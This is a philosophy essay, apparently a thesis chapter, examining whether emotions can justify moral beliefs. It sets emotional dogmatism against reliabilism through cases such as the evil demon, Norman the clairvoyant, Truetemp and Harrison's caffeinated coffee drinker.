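Milona's *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* defends the comparison between emotion and perception by reinterpreting reasons for emotions. Jake's reason to be at work this evening is really a reason to intend to go there, because being somewhere isn't a response to anything (a coffee mug can be at work too). Milona suggests that reasons for emotions are also really reasons for intentions. If a politician's lie is a reason for a voter to be angry, it is a reason for the voter to intend to do what would bring the anger about, such as focusing on the lie. There can be reasons of this kind for perceptions too. Maria may have a reason to see the Grand Canyon, and nobody infers from this that sight is a kind of reasoning.

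Milona's main argument that emotions have no reasons of a deeper kind concerns Adrian, who is terrified as he is about to step onto a glass walkway over a cliff, even though he knows the glass will hold him. Brady calls it irrational to fear a house spider that one judges harmless. But Milona thinks Adrian deserves no criticism at all, because a healthy disposition to fear ought to react to what looks like a sheer drop. Someone who knowingly believed a falsehood, however, would always be open to criticism. Adrian is more like the audience at a ventriloquist's show, who hear the puppet speak even though they know it doesn't. If Milona is right about Adrian, then Brogaard and Chudnoff were also too quick to attribute an emotion's resistance to evidence to irrationality.

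Other emotions fit this treatment less well. Milona himself describes a basketball coach who is furious with a player for missing a decisive shot. The coach thinks the player trained less than the others because he didn't care, though the coach knows, or ought to know, that the player was recovering from an injury. We would naturally call the anger unreasonable. A defender of Milona could say that only the coach's belief is at fault and that the anger merely follows from it. But then whether the anger can justify anything depends on whether that belief is justified, so Cowan's point about dependence applies again. Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, call the objection from such dependence important but underappreciated. Even if emotions, like perceptions, escape rational criticism, it doesn't follow that they justify beliefs as immediately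 as perceptions do.

### Reasoning from the emotion

All these replies assume that the emotion comes before the awareness of value. Mueller (2021) defends the opposite view against Mitchell's criticisms, holding that an emotion is a response to a value the person is already aware of. On this view, the observant interviewer would be suspicious because she was already aware of the candidate's dishonesty, so her suspicion could not be what revealed it to her.

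Another rival keeps the emotion as evidence but gives up the claim that its support is immediate. On this view, the interviewer infers her belief from her suspicion, much as one infers the temperature from a thermometer:

1. I feel suspicious of this candidate.
2. When I feel suspicious of candidates, they usually turn out to be dishonest.
3. So this candidate is probably dishonest.

The suspicion easily supports the first premise. As Carter notes, even people who reject the justificatory thesis can accept that an emotion justifies the belief that one has it. The second premise needs evidence. A recruiter who has followed the careers of people she was suspicious of may have plenty. A novice who judges people equally well has none, and on this view her suspicion does not yet justify her belief. The biased interviewer probably has none either, since he votes against the women he distrusts and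 never finds out how they would have behaved. But if friends have assured him that he is a good judge of character, that misleading evidence could justify his belief.

This account explains why people check a frightening noise and why a mere feeling should bear on the truth. But it sets a demanding standard for ordinary believers. A child who is indignant at a cruel trick has never assessed how reliable her indignation has been, and it would be surprising if that alone left her with no justification for thinking the trick cruel.

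The inference also requires a way to establish the emotion's track record. An interviewer can discover dishonesty without relying on suspicion, for instance by finding that a reference was forged. Anna would find it harder to check whether her guilt has followed real wrongdoing, because she would need to identify wrongdoing by some means other than guilt. András Szigeti and Brady have each argued that emotions can contribute to moral knowledge only if people can also gain that knowledge without them. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* replies to this objection. If people can gain moral knowledge without emotions, emotions are a useful shortcut. Otherwise, nobody could gather the evidence for the second premise, and the inference could never justify a moral belief.

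## A subject deceived by a demon: whether reliability is needed

Emotional dogmatists and emotional reliabilists disagree about Ben, whose strict upbringing makes him feel guilty about harmless pleasures. If unreliable guilt justifies the beliefs of even one such person, emotional reliabilism is false. Internalists have a well-known argument that reliability is never necessary for justification, based on the case of someone deceived far more thoroughly than Ben.

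### The new evil demon problem

Descartes imagined a demon that fed him experiences of a world that did not exist, and asked how he could know that he was not its victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* distinguishes this sceptical problem from a newer one, which is whether the victim's beliefs are justified. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, suppose that a demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and inference unreliable, while our experiences and reasoning are just what they would have been otherwise. They conclude that we would be just as well justified. On their view, to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well the believer has pursued the truth, and an improbable misfortune that she has no reason to suspect does not count against her.

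In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham presents the standard version of the case with two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her psychological duplicate, floats in a vat while a computer gives her the same experiences. Both believe that there is a tree ahead, but only Norma is right. Yet it is hard to say what else Vicki should have believed, since she seems to see a tree and has no sign that a computer is producing her experiences. On the simplest form of process reliabilism, Norma's belief is justified and Vicki's isn't.

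Some reliabilists accept that result. Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor hold that justification has to be a good route to truth, and that Vicki has no such route. Such reliabilists usually grant that Vicki is rational but suggest that internalists have mistaken her rationality for justification. Many internalists would answer that this sort of rationality is what they mean by justification.

#### Strong and weak justification

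Goldman tried to accommodate both reactions in a 1988 paper, which Mattey, in *Reliabilism*, explains in detail. Someone in a prescientific culture makes a prediction by a method that everyone around him approves, such as astrology. We hesitate to call his belief justified, because the method is bad. We also hesitate to call it unjustified, because he has no means of finding the flaw. Goldman's explanation is that the word covers two things. A belief is strongly justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing in the believer's mind undermines that process. A belief is weakly justified if it is badly formed but the believer is blameless. Goldman treats four conditions as sufficient for weak justification:

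1. The process that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer does not think it is unreliable.
3. She has no reliable way of telling that it is.
4. No process that she thinks reliable would lead her to that conclusion if she used it.

Vicki meets all four, so her belief is weakly but not strongly justified. In *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, Ball and Blome-Tillmann write that distinguishing notions of justification in this way is now the standard response.

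The distinction also separates cases that emotional dogmatism treats alike. If everyone Ben has met shares his household's view of pleasure, his beliefs may be weakly justified. The biased interviewer probably fails the third condition, because he could look up how often he has distrusted women and how those he rejected did elsewhere. Goldman admits that the notion of an available method is vague, so many cases will be unclear.

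Weak justification may still be too little for Vicki. Mattey observes that it is a purely negative notion, which may not satisfy an internalist. A second victim in a vat might, because of an undetectable quirk in her brain, be convinced that there is a tree behind her although she has had no experience of one. She would be as blameless as Vicki, but Vicki seems better justified because she has an experience that supports her belief. None of Goldman's four conditions is about experience.

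#### Reliability in normal conditions

Other reliabilists say Vicki's beliefs are justified because her way of forming them is reliable in certain privileged circumstances. Goldman once proposed using worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He dropped this proposal within two years, partly because creatures in a very different world might detect things by "clairvoyance waves" as we do by light, and their beliefs would seem justified too. Tyler Burge appeals instead to the conditions in which a perceptual system acquired its capacities. Human vision is reliable in those conditions, so on his view it still supports Vicki's beliefs in the vat.

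Graham asks why reliability in one place should matter in another, when Scottish banknotes won't buy coffee in New Jersey. He answers that justification comes in grades. A car's engine can run properly while the car is on a garage lift and going nowhere. Vicki's vision likewise functions normally, and what counts as normal depends on how vision worked when it reliably produced true beliefs. Her beliefs therefore have the lowest grade of justification but lack the grades that require a normal environment.

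This reply may not extend from vision to emotion. Burge notes that a rabbit's sense of danger could be mostly wrong even in the rabbit's normal environment, because fleeing from many shadows harms the rabbit less than missing one fox. He denies that such a state would give epistemic support to a belief, even if it made fleeing sensible. If human fear is like that, the reply can't appeal to its reliability in normal conditions to justify a deceived person's belief. Indignation raises the same question, because if it evolved mainly to hold groups together, it might have done that well without being accurate about wrongdoing.

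### Two people who fear a snake

Harrison thinks that emotional reliabilism can survive the demon even if reliabilism about beliefs in general cannot. She compares S, an ordinary person, with S\*, her counterpart in a demon's world. Each has an experience of a snake approaching, with its erratic movements, hissing and sharp fangs. Each feels afraid and concludes that the snake is fearsome. According to emotional reliabilism, S's fear justifies her belief and S\*'s does not. Harrison's argument that this result is harmless assumes that a thing is fearsome if and only if it merits fear. It runs roughly as follows:

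1. S's fear reliably responds to the features that make things fearsome, such as fangs.
2. S\* is psychologically identical to S, so her fear reliably responds to the same features.
3. Yet S\*'s fear is an unreliable guide to what is fearsome, because the demon has made it so.
4. The demon can have done this only by changing what merits fear in S\*'s world.
5. S and S\* therefore differ in a relevant respect, and it is no objection to a theory that it treats their beliefs differently.

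The second step doesn't follow. Being psychologically identical to S guarantees that S\* has the same experiences, but not that there is a snake near her. In the usual version of the case, the demon makes her hallucinate one. Her fear then leads to a false belief because there is no snake, although a real snake would merit fear in her world as it does in ours.

If S\* is hallucinating, her fear is an appropriate response to false information. Goldman's notion of conditional reliability fits her case well if we extend it from beliefs to experiences, because her fear would mostly lead to true beliefs if what she seemed to see were real. An emotional reliabilist could require only that an emotion be conditionally reliable, and attribute S\*'s errors to her vision. But this would change Harrison's condition that basing beliefs about value on emotions must be reliable. In a world of hallucinated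 snakes, most beliefs formed that way are false. Without the change, emotional reliabilism still faces the original demon problem.

The last step also faces a difficulty. Suppose the snakes are real, but the demon has secretly removed their venom and made everything else S\* fears equally harmless. These things no longer merit fear, so S and S\* differ in the way Harrison describes. But S\* cannot know this, and her fear seems as reasonable as S's. Internalists already accept that the deceived person's surroundings differ from ours, since there are trees in the park and none in the vat, but they deny that such differences affect justification. Harrison would need to explain why a difference in what merits fear should affect justification when a difference in trees does not.

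### Indignation at a cruelty that never took place

Her argument is stronger for moral emotions, where the kind of mistake the demon causes matters more. Suppose the demon makes Ruth hallucinate a care worker slapping a confused old man for spilling his tea. She is indignant and believes that the worker treated him cruelly. Ruth is wrong about what happened, but not about the value of such an act. If her indignation also leads her to believe that slapping a confused man for spilling his tea is cruel, that belief is true. Readers of novels form moral beliefs from invented events in much the same way. Ruth's indignation might therefore be a good guide to which kinds of act are wrong, even if it is hopeless for telling which wrongs have occurred around her.

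To make Ruth mistaken about value, a demon would have to leave the facts visible and make her emotions fit them badly. It could make her indignant at people who hum, but then she would no longer be a psychological duplicate of someone with ordinary emotions. Or it could leave her emotions alone and try to change which acts are wrong. Most moral philosophers think this is impossible if everything else stays the same, because two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some other way, such as in the pain they cause or the motive behind them. The demon could give the slap a hidden justification, but then Ruth would again be missing a fact. So if a person's moral emotions are accurate, those of a duplicate who knew all the same relevant facts would be accurate too. Harrison's conclusion seems right for this restricted class of cases.

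But a person can make mistakes about value without any demon. Ben knows what he did last night, but his guilt leads him to believe wrongly that it mattered. Many people who grant that Vicki is justified will hesitate to say the same of Ben, and perhaps of Srinivasan's character Radha, whose society has distorted her moral emotions. This may be because Ben could correct his error by thinking harder about pleasure and harm, whereas Vicki could never discover the vat by thinking. Whatever the explanation, the intuition behind the demon problem is firm when a person is wrong about the facts and much less firm when she is wrong about their value. An internalist about moral emotions therefore can't assume that what people say about Vicki also holds for Ben.

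### The dark room and the brain in a vat

If reliability is unnecessary, something else must explain why deceived people are justified. Dogmatists say the experience itself does. Kriegel doubts this, but begins with a case, Dark Room, that makes their view attractive. You wake from a nap in an unfamiliar, pitch-dark room, and a voice asks whether there is a laptop in it. You ought to suspend judgment. Then the lights come on, you have a vivid experience of a laptop in front of you, and the voice asks again. Now you ought to believe there is one, and it would be oddly cautious not to.

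A reliabilist can say that your belief becomes justified because a visual mechanism that is reliable in good light has started working. Smithies, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, rejects explanations of this kind because a brain in a vat with the same mental life would have justification for the same beliefs. Kriegel applies the argument to Dark Room by supposing that scientists remove your brain while you sleep and keep it in a vat for twenty years, feeding it the kinds of stimulation it would probably have received outside. One day it has the experience of waking in the dark room and then seeing the laptop. It still seems right for the brain to suspend judgment before the lights seem to come on and to believe afterwards, although its experiences are now thoroughly unreliable. If the same thing explains both cases, reliability can't be the explanation, and the obvious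 alternative is the conscious experience. Smithies also supports this conclusion with blindsight, in which people can detect things they don't consciously see.

Kriegel accepts the verdict about the vat but explains it differently. When the lights come on, you have an experience of a laptop and a long-standing, justified belief that such experiences are usually accurate. On his view, the experience justifies your belief that a laptop is there only in combination with this second belief. You have good grounds for the second belief because you have often wanted your laptop, acted on what you saw, and ended up using it. That would be an incredible coincidence if your visual experiences did not mostly lead to true beliefs. The brain in the vat has the same belief and, Kriegel says, the same grounds, so it too is justified. On this view, a person can be justified without being reliable, but only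 if she is justified in thinking that she is reliable.

Kriegel says that Smithies overlooks this possibility, though Smithies does mention the view that perceptual experience justifies beliefs with the help of justified beliefs about its own reliability. Smithies means to leave open whether that view is correct. His main claim is that the justification comes from conscious experience, which could be true either way.

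Lehrer and Cohen had drawn a similar lesson from their own problem. They proposed that a person is justified only if her reliability is probable given everything else she accepts. They called this personal justification, and contrasted it with verific justification, which must remain when all her errors are removed. A demon's victim has only the personal kind. The contrast resembles Goldman's, but personal justification is more demanding than blamelessness, because the person must have a favourable view of her own reliability. Lehrer and Cohen knew that this might seem too intellectual, but answered that someone who can't assess her own reliability may have plenty of true information without having knowledge. Kriegel suggests that the belief in one's own reliability is usually tacit, and that if infants and simple animals lack it, denying that they have justified beliefs may not be a serious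 problem.

#### Letters from nowhere

Kriegel requires the second belief because he thinks that a feeling alone has no connection with truth. He imagines Jimmy, who receives anonymous letters about matters he knows nothing about, such as the number of beetle species in Tasmania, and believes whatever he reads in them. Jimmy's beliefs are unjustified, even if he holds them tentatively, because he has no reason to think the letters accurate. Kriegel thinks that an experience likewise doesn't justify a belief unless one has some reason to trust experiences of that kind.

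A dogmatist will object that the letters don't make anything seem true to Jimmy. He reads that there are 73 species, but it does not appear to him that there are. Kriegel accepts this difference and concludes that a better test would be a realistic case in which people have appearances but less reason to trust them. He thinks moral emotions are such a case.

### Why Kriegel trusts moral emotions less

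Kriegel argues that emotions do present things as good or bad, much as vision presents things as round or square. Like the perceptual theorists, he points out that emotions arise involuntarily. He adds that they probably evolved to track value quickly and roughly, and that people often take them at face value instead of reasoning from them. If presenting an appearance were enough to justify a belief, indignation should support a moral belief as directly as sight supports a belief about a laptop.

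He thinks it plainly does not. Suppose you suddenly feel suspicious of someone and judge him dishonest without looking for further evidence. Few people would be as confident that you are justified as they were about the laptop. Kriegel's explanation is that adults have learned to be wary of their anger, suspicion and guilt, because acting on these emotions uncritically has served them less well than acting on what they see. So their belief that emotions are reliable is less justified than their belief that sight is. He infers that the belief about sight contributed to the justification in Dark Room, and that we failed to notice it because we take the reliability of our eyes for granted.

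The inference is open to doubt, because a dogmatist can explain the same wariness by saying that adults know their suspicions often mislead them and that this knowledge is a defeater. Kriegel tries to exclude this reading with the case of Mona, who has learned that spheres look like cubes to her and cubes look like spheres. When something looks spherical to her, Kriegel thinks it would be odd to say that she has some justification for believing it is a sphere, which her knowledge then instantly defeats. But many people would find that description natural, and the case can't decide the matter, because Mona has positive reason to distrust her eyes. A better test would be someone with no view about her own reliability, perhaps a small child who feels guilty for the first time after pushing her brother. On Kriegel's view, her guilt gives her no justification for believing that she did wrong,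 while on the dogmatist's view it gives her some.

Kriegel's evidence about moral emotions also has its own weakness. He judges their reliability, as he judges that of vision, by whether acting on them has led to desirable outcomes. This works for seeing a laptop, because you can type on it only if it is there. It may work fairly well for fear too, but it works badly for indignation and guilt. A nurse who reports a cruel colleague may lose her job even though her indignation was accurate, and a man who confesses out of well-founded guilt may lose a friend. Moral emotions may therefore be more accurate than their results suggest. On Kriegel's account, though, that accuracy wouldn't help justify the nurse's belief unless she had some other reason to trust her indignation.

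Kriegel allows beliefs about reliability to be narrow or broad, and he requires only that one suitable belief of this kind be justified. Anna might not trust her emotions in general but still have good reason to trust her guilt about broken promises, perhaps because the friends she has let down have usually agreed with it. So Kriegel's argument does not imply that moral emotions never justify beliefs. But people differ in which of their emotions they have grounds to trust, and Ben too may have grounds to trust his guilt, if everyone he respects has told him that guilt is the voice of conscience.

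### Whether the justification is still immediate

On Kriegel's view, an emotion that justifies a moral belief does not do so immediately, since the believer must also have justification for believing that the emotion is reliable. Anna, for example, can accept what her guilt presents to her without inferring anything or thinking about its track record, while her belief that it is reliable stays in the background. Her moral belief would then be psychologically direct but would still depend on other beliefs for its justification. Psychological directness is therefore not enough for emotions to end the regress of moral reasons.

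A dogmatist might restore immediacy by requiring only that the person have no reason to doubt her emotion. Kriegel replies that if she must be justified in believing that there is no such reason, her justification again depends on another belief. If there merely has to be no such reason, whether or not she is aware of this, he argues that nothing connects her feeling with the truth. He makes the same objection to the reply that the emotion provides only prima facie justification, because even that is justification for thinking something true.

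The dogmatist can give a better answer by asking how the belief about reliability could ever become justified. You learned to trust your eyes by seeing a laptop, reaching for it and feeling the keys. If those experiences could not justify anything until you were already justified in trusting them, you could never have started. The difficulty is clearest for the brain in the vat, which has never used a laptop there and has only had experiences of using one. Its evidence that its experiences are accurate therefore consists of more experiences. Lehrer and Cohen avoid the regress by accepting coherentism, which leaves no room for immediate justification.

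Kriegel admits that his account leaves this problem unsolved. He would solve it by holding that some beliefs rest on direct acquaintance with whatever makes them true. For moral beliefs, this would apparently require acquaintance with an act's wrongness or with the features that make it wrong. Brogaard and Chudnoff have already questioned whether emotions provide such acquaintance.

The dogmatist's answer may be even stronger for moral emotions than for sight. If people can recognise wrongdoing only through their emotions, nobody could gather the evidence for Kriegel's second belief, just as nobody could gather it for the premise about track records in the interviewer's inference from her suspicion.

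## Reliable emotions with a strange cause: whether reliability is enough

The deceived person in the demon cases seems justified even though she forms beliefs unreliably. In other cases, a person's beliefs come from a reliable source but she has no idea why she keeps getting things right, and many philosophers judge that she is not justified. Emotional reliabilism holds that reliability is sufficient as well as necessary for justification, so one convincing case of the second kind involving an emotion would refute it.

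### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour published the best-known case in 1980, in which a man named Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Process reliabilism seems to imply that his belief is justified, since a reliable process produced it.

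BonJour denies that reliability is enough to justify a belief. Beddor (2026) explains the argument in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. BonJour asks whether Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If Norman does, and relies on this, he is relying on something he has no reason to believe. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should dismiss the thought as a hunch. BonJour concludes that Norman is irrational to keep the belief in either case.

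Keith Lehrer's case replaces clairvoyance with a machine. While operating on Mr Truetemp's brain, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer and a device that makes Truetemp think of the temperature the thermometer records. Truetemp is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks a thermometer. He accepts the thought that it is 104 degrees, and the thought is true. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, but philosophers also use the case to argue that his belief isn't justified.

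Goldman accepts that people react this way but thinks their reaction is a poor guide. In his view, people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with mental lists of good and bad methods, which they originally sorted by reliability. Clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list, so people condemn Norman even after hearing that his clairvoyance works. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, replies that this doesn't explain the reaction to Truetemp. A thermometer in the brain resembles nothing on either list, so one would expect people to have no clear opinion about him, rather than a negative one.

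Nagel suggests that people see both men as unreliable. The device gives Truetemp accurate thoughts, but he then accepts them without any conscious reason, and accepting odd thoughts in that way generally leads to error. A series of true beliefs doesn't show that he is reliable, because reliability depends on how a process tends to turn out. Lehrer did stipulate that the device also causes the acceptance, which might make the whole process reliable. Nagel thinks we can read the story that way only with effort, and that we then find it hard to judge Truetemp intuitively, because we are bad at imagining someone who forms beliefs without any self-conscious checking. Beebe makes a related complaint in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*. People who gain a new perceptual faculty normally go through a long and difficult adaptation, and Beebe finds that readers stop thinking Truetemp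 unjustified once they realise how much more than an implant he would need.

Another reply is that Norman has a defeater. Goldman pointed out in 1986 that if Norman had a clairvoyant power, he would surely have noticed signs of it by now, so their absence is evidence that he has none. Beddor tests this idea with a baby who has had no chance to notice such signs. Baby Norman sees his mother standing over the crib, hears the dog bark, and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to call all these beliefs justified, though he grants that some people will still consider the clairvoyant one less justified. If he is right, Norman's belief is unjustified because he has evidence against having such a power, and reliability might be enough for someone without such evidence.

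### Three emotional versions

#### Disgust at a stranger

Harrison adapts Norman's case to a woman whose moral disgust is completely reliable. Under ordinary conditions, she feels it only towards people of odious character. She has no evidence for or against her having this ability. She passes a stranger in the street, feels revulsion, and correctly concludes that he has an odious character. Harrison expects readers to say that the woman is not justified, as they would say of the interviewer with a bad feeling.

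But Harrison then objects to her own case. A person cannot detect what makes a character odious in a passing glance, so the woman must be detecting it by clairvoyance, and her disgust is only how she becomes aware of the result. Emotional reliabilists can therefore set the case aside, since their theory concerns emotions that are reliable in their own right.

Goldman's point about defeaters applies here too. Any adult knows that a glance at a stranger reveals little about his character. If we hesitate to call the woman justified, we may be assuming that she knows this and ought to distrust her revulsion.

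#### Strong coffee

In Harrison's second case, which doesn't involve clairvoyance, a woman buys a flat white every morning from a randomly chosen coffee shop. Unknown to her, some of the shops sell unusually strong coffee, which makes her nervous about the day ahead. By coincidence, on nearly every day when she drinks the strong coffee, something is coming that merits nervousness, such as a serious performance review or a meeting with a cruel colleague. Her nervousness is therefore almost always fitting, but Harrison thinks it doesn't justify her beliefs about the day, since she feels it only because of the coffee.

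The match between the coffee and her diary looks like a coincidence. Suppose she has something worth being nervous about on one working day in five. If she chooses coffee shops without regard to her diary, only about one in five of her nervous mornings will fall on such a day in the long run. The chance that ten strong coffees in a row would fall on the right days is about one in ten million.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes the two ways of counting that Goldman left open. The frequency sense counts only the beliefs a process actually produces, and by that measure the woman's nervousness in Harrison's case is reliable. The propensity sense also counts the beliefs the process would produce in other possible situations. She could easily have walked into a different shop and drunk strong coffee before a quiet day, and she would then have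 worried when nothing was wrong. A reliabilist who uses the propensity sense can therefore call her nervousness unreliable and agree with Harrison that it does not justify her beliefs. The case refutes only the frequency version of reliabilism, which was never the most attractive one.

Harrison might answer that the coffee makes her sensitive to real worries, so she would have stayed calm on a quiet day whatever she drank. Parts of her description suggest this, since she says that her emotional system is what tracks the worrying features of her day. But then the coffee helps her notice worries as spectacles help people see, and it is no longer obvious that she lacks justification. On either reading, it is also hard to tell what her nervousness contributes, because she presumably knows that she has a performance review and what could go wrong in it. That knowledge gives her good reason to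 think the review is worrying even if she doesn't feel nervous.

#### A benevolent demon

Carter describes a man, Tim, who feels fear when and only when something fearsome is present, admiration when and only when someone or something is admirable, and so on. Tim always takes his emotions at face value, so his beliefs about value are true. This is no coincidence, because a benevolent demon triggers each emotion at the right moment without Tim's knowledge. Without the demon, Tim would feel emotions at the wrong times and form mostly false beliefs. Carter finds it implausible that Tim's emotions justify his beliefs even prima facie.

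Someone who defends reliabilism against the caffeine case by appealing to nearby situations cannot use that defence here. If Tim had met a different dog, the demon would have adjusted his fear to suit it. As long as the demon does this consistently, Tim's emotions are as reliable in nearby situations as in the actual one. The problem seems to be that their reliability depends on the demon's ability to recognise what is fearsome rather than on Tim's own, and Tim only has to believe what he feels.

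Carter compares Tim with Duncan Pritchard's character Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps heating or cooling the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but only because the helper changes the facts to fit them. Tim's demon instead changes Tim's emotions to fit the facts, just as what someone sees should depend on what is there. Tim's case is therefore closer to ordinary sight than Temp's, and the verdict against him is less secure.

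Outside help alone doesn't seem to rule out justification. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche thought that God directly produces people's sensations when certain events occur in their bodies. If he were right, human sight would work much as Tim's fear does, but few people would conclude that nobody has ever been justified in believing what they saw. One could reply that in Malebranche's world human sight simply consists of God producing these sensations, whereas Tim has his own emotional system, whose faults the demon is covering up.

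That answer suits reliabilists who judge a process by how well it works in normal conditions, because normal conditions presumably do not include demons, and Tim is unreliable without his. But they could not give it if a surgeon had given Tim an implant that triggered fitting emotions. Beddor notes that the designer of Truetemp's device gave it a function, and that it is reliable in the conditions where it can perform that function. An implant designed to make Tim afraid of what is fearsome would be reliable in the same way. So Tim's case is the hardest of the three for a reliabilist, and the implant makes it harder.

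#### What the three subjects feel

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman's clairvoyance produces only a belief, without any experience like that of seeing. But the woman feels revulsion, the coffee drinker feels nervous, and Tim feels afraid. These emotions make things seem a certain way, so emotional dogmatism implies that all three people are justified unless they have defeaters. A dogmatist therefore cannot use these cases against reliabilism without giving up her own view. Anyone who thinks that Tim is unjustified must say that a felt emotion and a reliable process together are not enough for justification, and must find something that Anna has and Tim lacks.

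### A perspective on one's reliability, or a process of one's own

BonJour's explanation is that, from Norman's own perspective, his belief looks no better than a guess. Harrison quotes Michael Bergmann's standard statement of this idea as the subject's perspective objection. If a person isn't aware of what counts in favor of her belief, then as far as she can tell it is no different from "a stray hunch or an arbitrary conviction". From her perspective, it would be an accident if the belief were true, so it isn't justified.

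How this applies to emotions depends on what the person has to be aware of. If she only needs to be aware of the feeling her belief rests on, all three subjects pass and the objection doesn't explain what is wrong with them. If she must also be aware that such feelings tend to be accurate, the woman in the street fails, and so does Anna, unless she has some view of how accurate her guilt is. Tim might pass. If the dogs he feared have usually turned out to bite and the people he admired have usually deserved it, he has excellent evidence that his emotions are accurate, whatever causes them.

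The demanding version therefore gives up immediate justification, as Kriegel's view does. Harrison notes that Bergmann himself also uses the objection against internalists.

BonJour also calls Norman irresponsible, but Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility. Emotions give some reason to share this doubt. We can reasonably tell a man to look for evidence before he acts on a hunch about the President, but someone who sees a cruel trick and feels indignant has not obviously neglected any duty by believing at once that it was cruel.

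Externalists need an explanation that doesn't depend on what the subject is aware of. John Greco argues that Norman's clairvoyance is not part of his cognitive character, the settled set of abilities and habits with which he forms beliefs. Greco wants to exclude "strange and fleeting processes", and he lists some signs that a person has integrated a process into her thinking. It produces beliefs fairly often, those beliefs are connected to her others, and she gives them up when she meets evidence against them. Norman's clairvoyance seems to do badly on all three. Greco allows that a clairvoyant whose power did better on them could gain knowledge from it.

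Jack Lyons looks instead at where the process came from. He thinks a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as sight does. Norman's power seems more like the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. Lyons contrasts him with an extraterrestrial whose species evolved clairvoyance and who seems justified in trusting it. Beddor adds a cousin of the extraterrestrial who was born without the power but gained it from radioactive waste an hour after her birth. He thinks she is just as justified as her relatives, which suggests that the origin of her power doesn't determine whether she is justified. Lyons's condition may also be too easy for emotions to meet. Ben's guilt about pleasure grew out of a natural capacity and a great deal of teaching, so only its unreliability counts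 against it.

Intuitions about such people also vary with the example. Srinivasan's character Nour senses a host's racism but, like Norman, cannot explain how she does it. Many people nevertheless judge her justified.

### Adding evidence to reliability

Juan Comesaña accepts that reliability alone is not enough and combines reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. On his account, a belief is justified if and only if the person bases it on some evidence, and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable type of process. Norman's belief just pops into his head, so he bases it on nothing and is not justified. Harrison's emotional version of the view has three conditions for an emotion to justify S's belief that e:

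1. The content of S's emotion is evidence for e.
2. S forms the belief that e on the basis of the emotion.
3. Forming it on that basis is a reliable process.

Harrison grants the last two and asks what the first requires. She takes evidence to be something the person can find by reflection, because the repair was supposed to satisfy internalists. This leads to a dilemma much like the one she posed for restricted dogmatism. If the content of an emotion is the non-evaluative features it responds to, a woman in awe of a painting often cannot say what those features are, and then her awe cannot justify believing that the painting is beautiful. If the content is the value itself, she can easily find it by reflection, but so can the coffee drinker, whose day strikes her as worrying, so the coffee drinker would be justified too.

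The first half of the dilemma should not worry Comesaña much. An emotion can respond to features that it does not represent. Fear may respond to the speed of a snake's movements while representing the snake only as dangerous. Similarly, it is more natural to say that awe represents the painting as awe-inspiring, and the woman has access to that content.

The second half depends entirely on the caffeine case. Unlike dogmatism, Comesaña's view also requires reliability, so it excludes the biased interviewer if his bias usually misleads him. It also excludes the coffee drinker if reliability means a propensity to produce true beliefs and her success is a coincidence.

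Tim's belief still meets the conditions, because his fear presents the dog as fearsome, he bases his belief on the fear, and the demon makes the process reliable. Requiring evidence excludes Norman's belief because he has none, but it cannot exclude a belief based on a vivid emotion with a strange cause. Harrison's objection would have been stronger if she had used Tim here instead of the coffee drinker.

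She also considers letting any mental state count as evidence, whether or not the person can find it by reflection, but sets this option aside because many philosophers deny that it is internalist. That is a weak reason, since a reliabilist who wants to repair reliabilism need not care whether the result counts as internalist. A better reason is that the change would make the evidence condition easier to meet, and Tim already meets it.

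### Greco's repair and Harrison's objection

The other repair uses Greco's idea of integration. Harrison states it as two conditions. Basing the belief on the emotion must be a reliable process, and that process must be sufficiently integrated within the person's cognitive character. She thinks this repair starts from the right thought, that the coffee drinker's success has nothing to do with skill. But she argues that integration is too coarse to separate good cases from bad ones.

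The coffee drinker's worries about her day connect with many of her other beliefs, including those about her workplace, her colleagues and the importance of her career. So her nervousness appears to be well integrated, even though coffee causes it. Harrison then changes the case of the biased interviewer so that nearly all the professional women he distrusts at work happen to be duplicitous. His suspicion is now reliable, and it fits with his other beliefs, such as that men have better characters and that ambitious women are untrustworthy. He meets both conditions, but it seems wrong to say that his suspicion justifies his beliefs.

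One could reply that Greco also requires sensitivity to counterevidence. A prejudiced man often explains away signs that a woman is honest, and if this interviewer does so, his suspicion interacts with his other beliefs but isn't properly integrated with them. This reply helps with many real prejudices. But Harrison could stipulate that the interviewer would abandon his suspicion if he saw proof of a woman's honesty, and his initial suspicion would seem no better justified.

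A better reply is that Harrison's two conditions are weaker than Greco's. She asks separately whether the process is reliable and whether it is integrated. Greco requires the belief to come from "stable and reliable dispositions" that make up the person's character, so the disposition itself must be reliable. The interviewer's disposition to distrust women would mislead him in almost any other workplace, and it succeeds in this one only because of who happens to work there. The coffee drinker's disposition to worry after strong coffee is no more reliable. Both people therefore meet Harrison's conditions but not Greco's.

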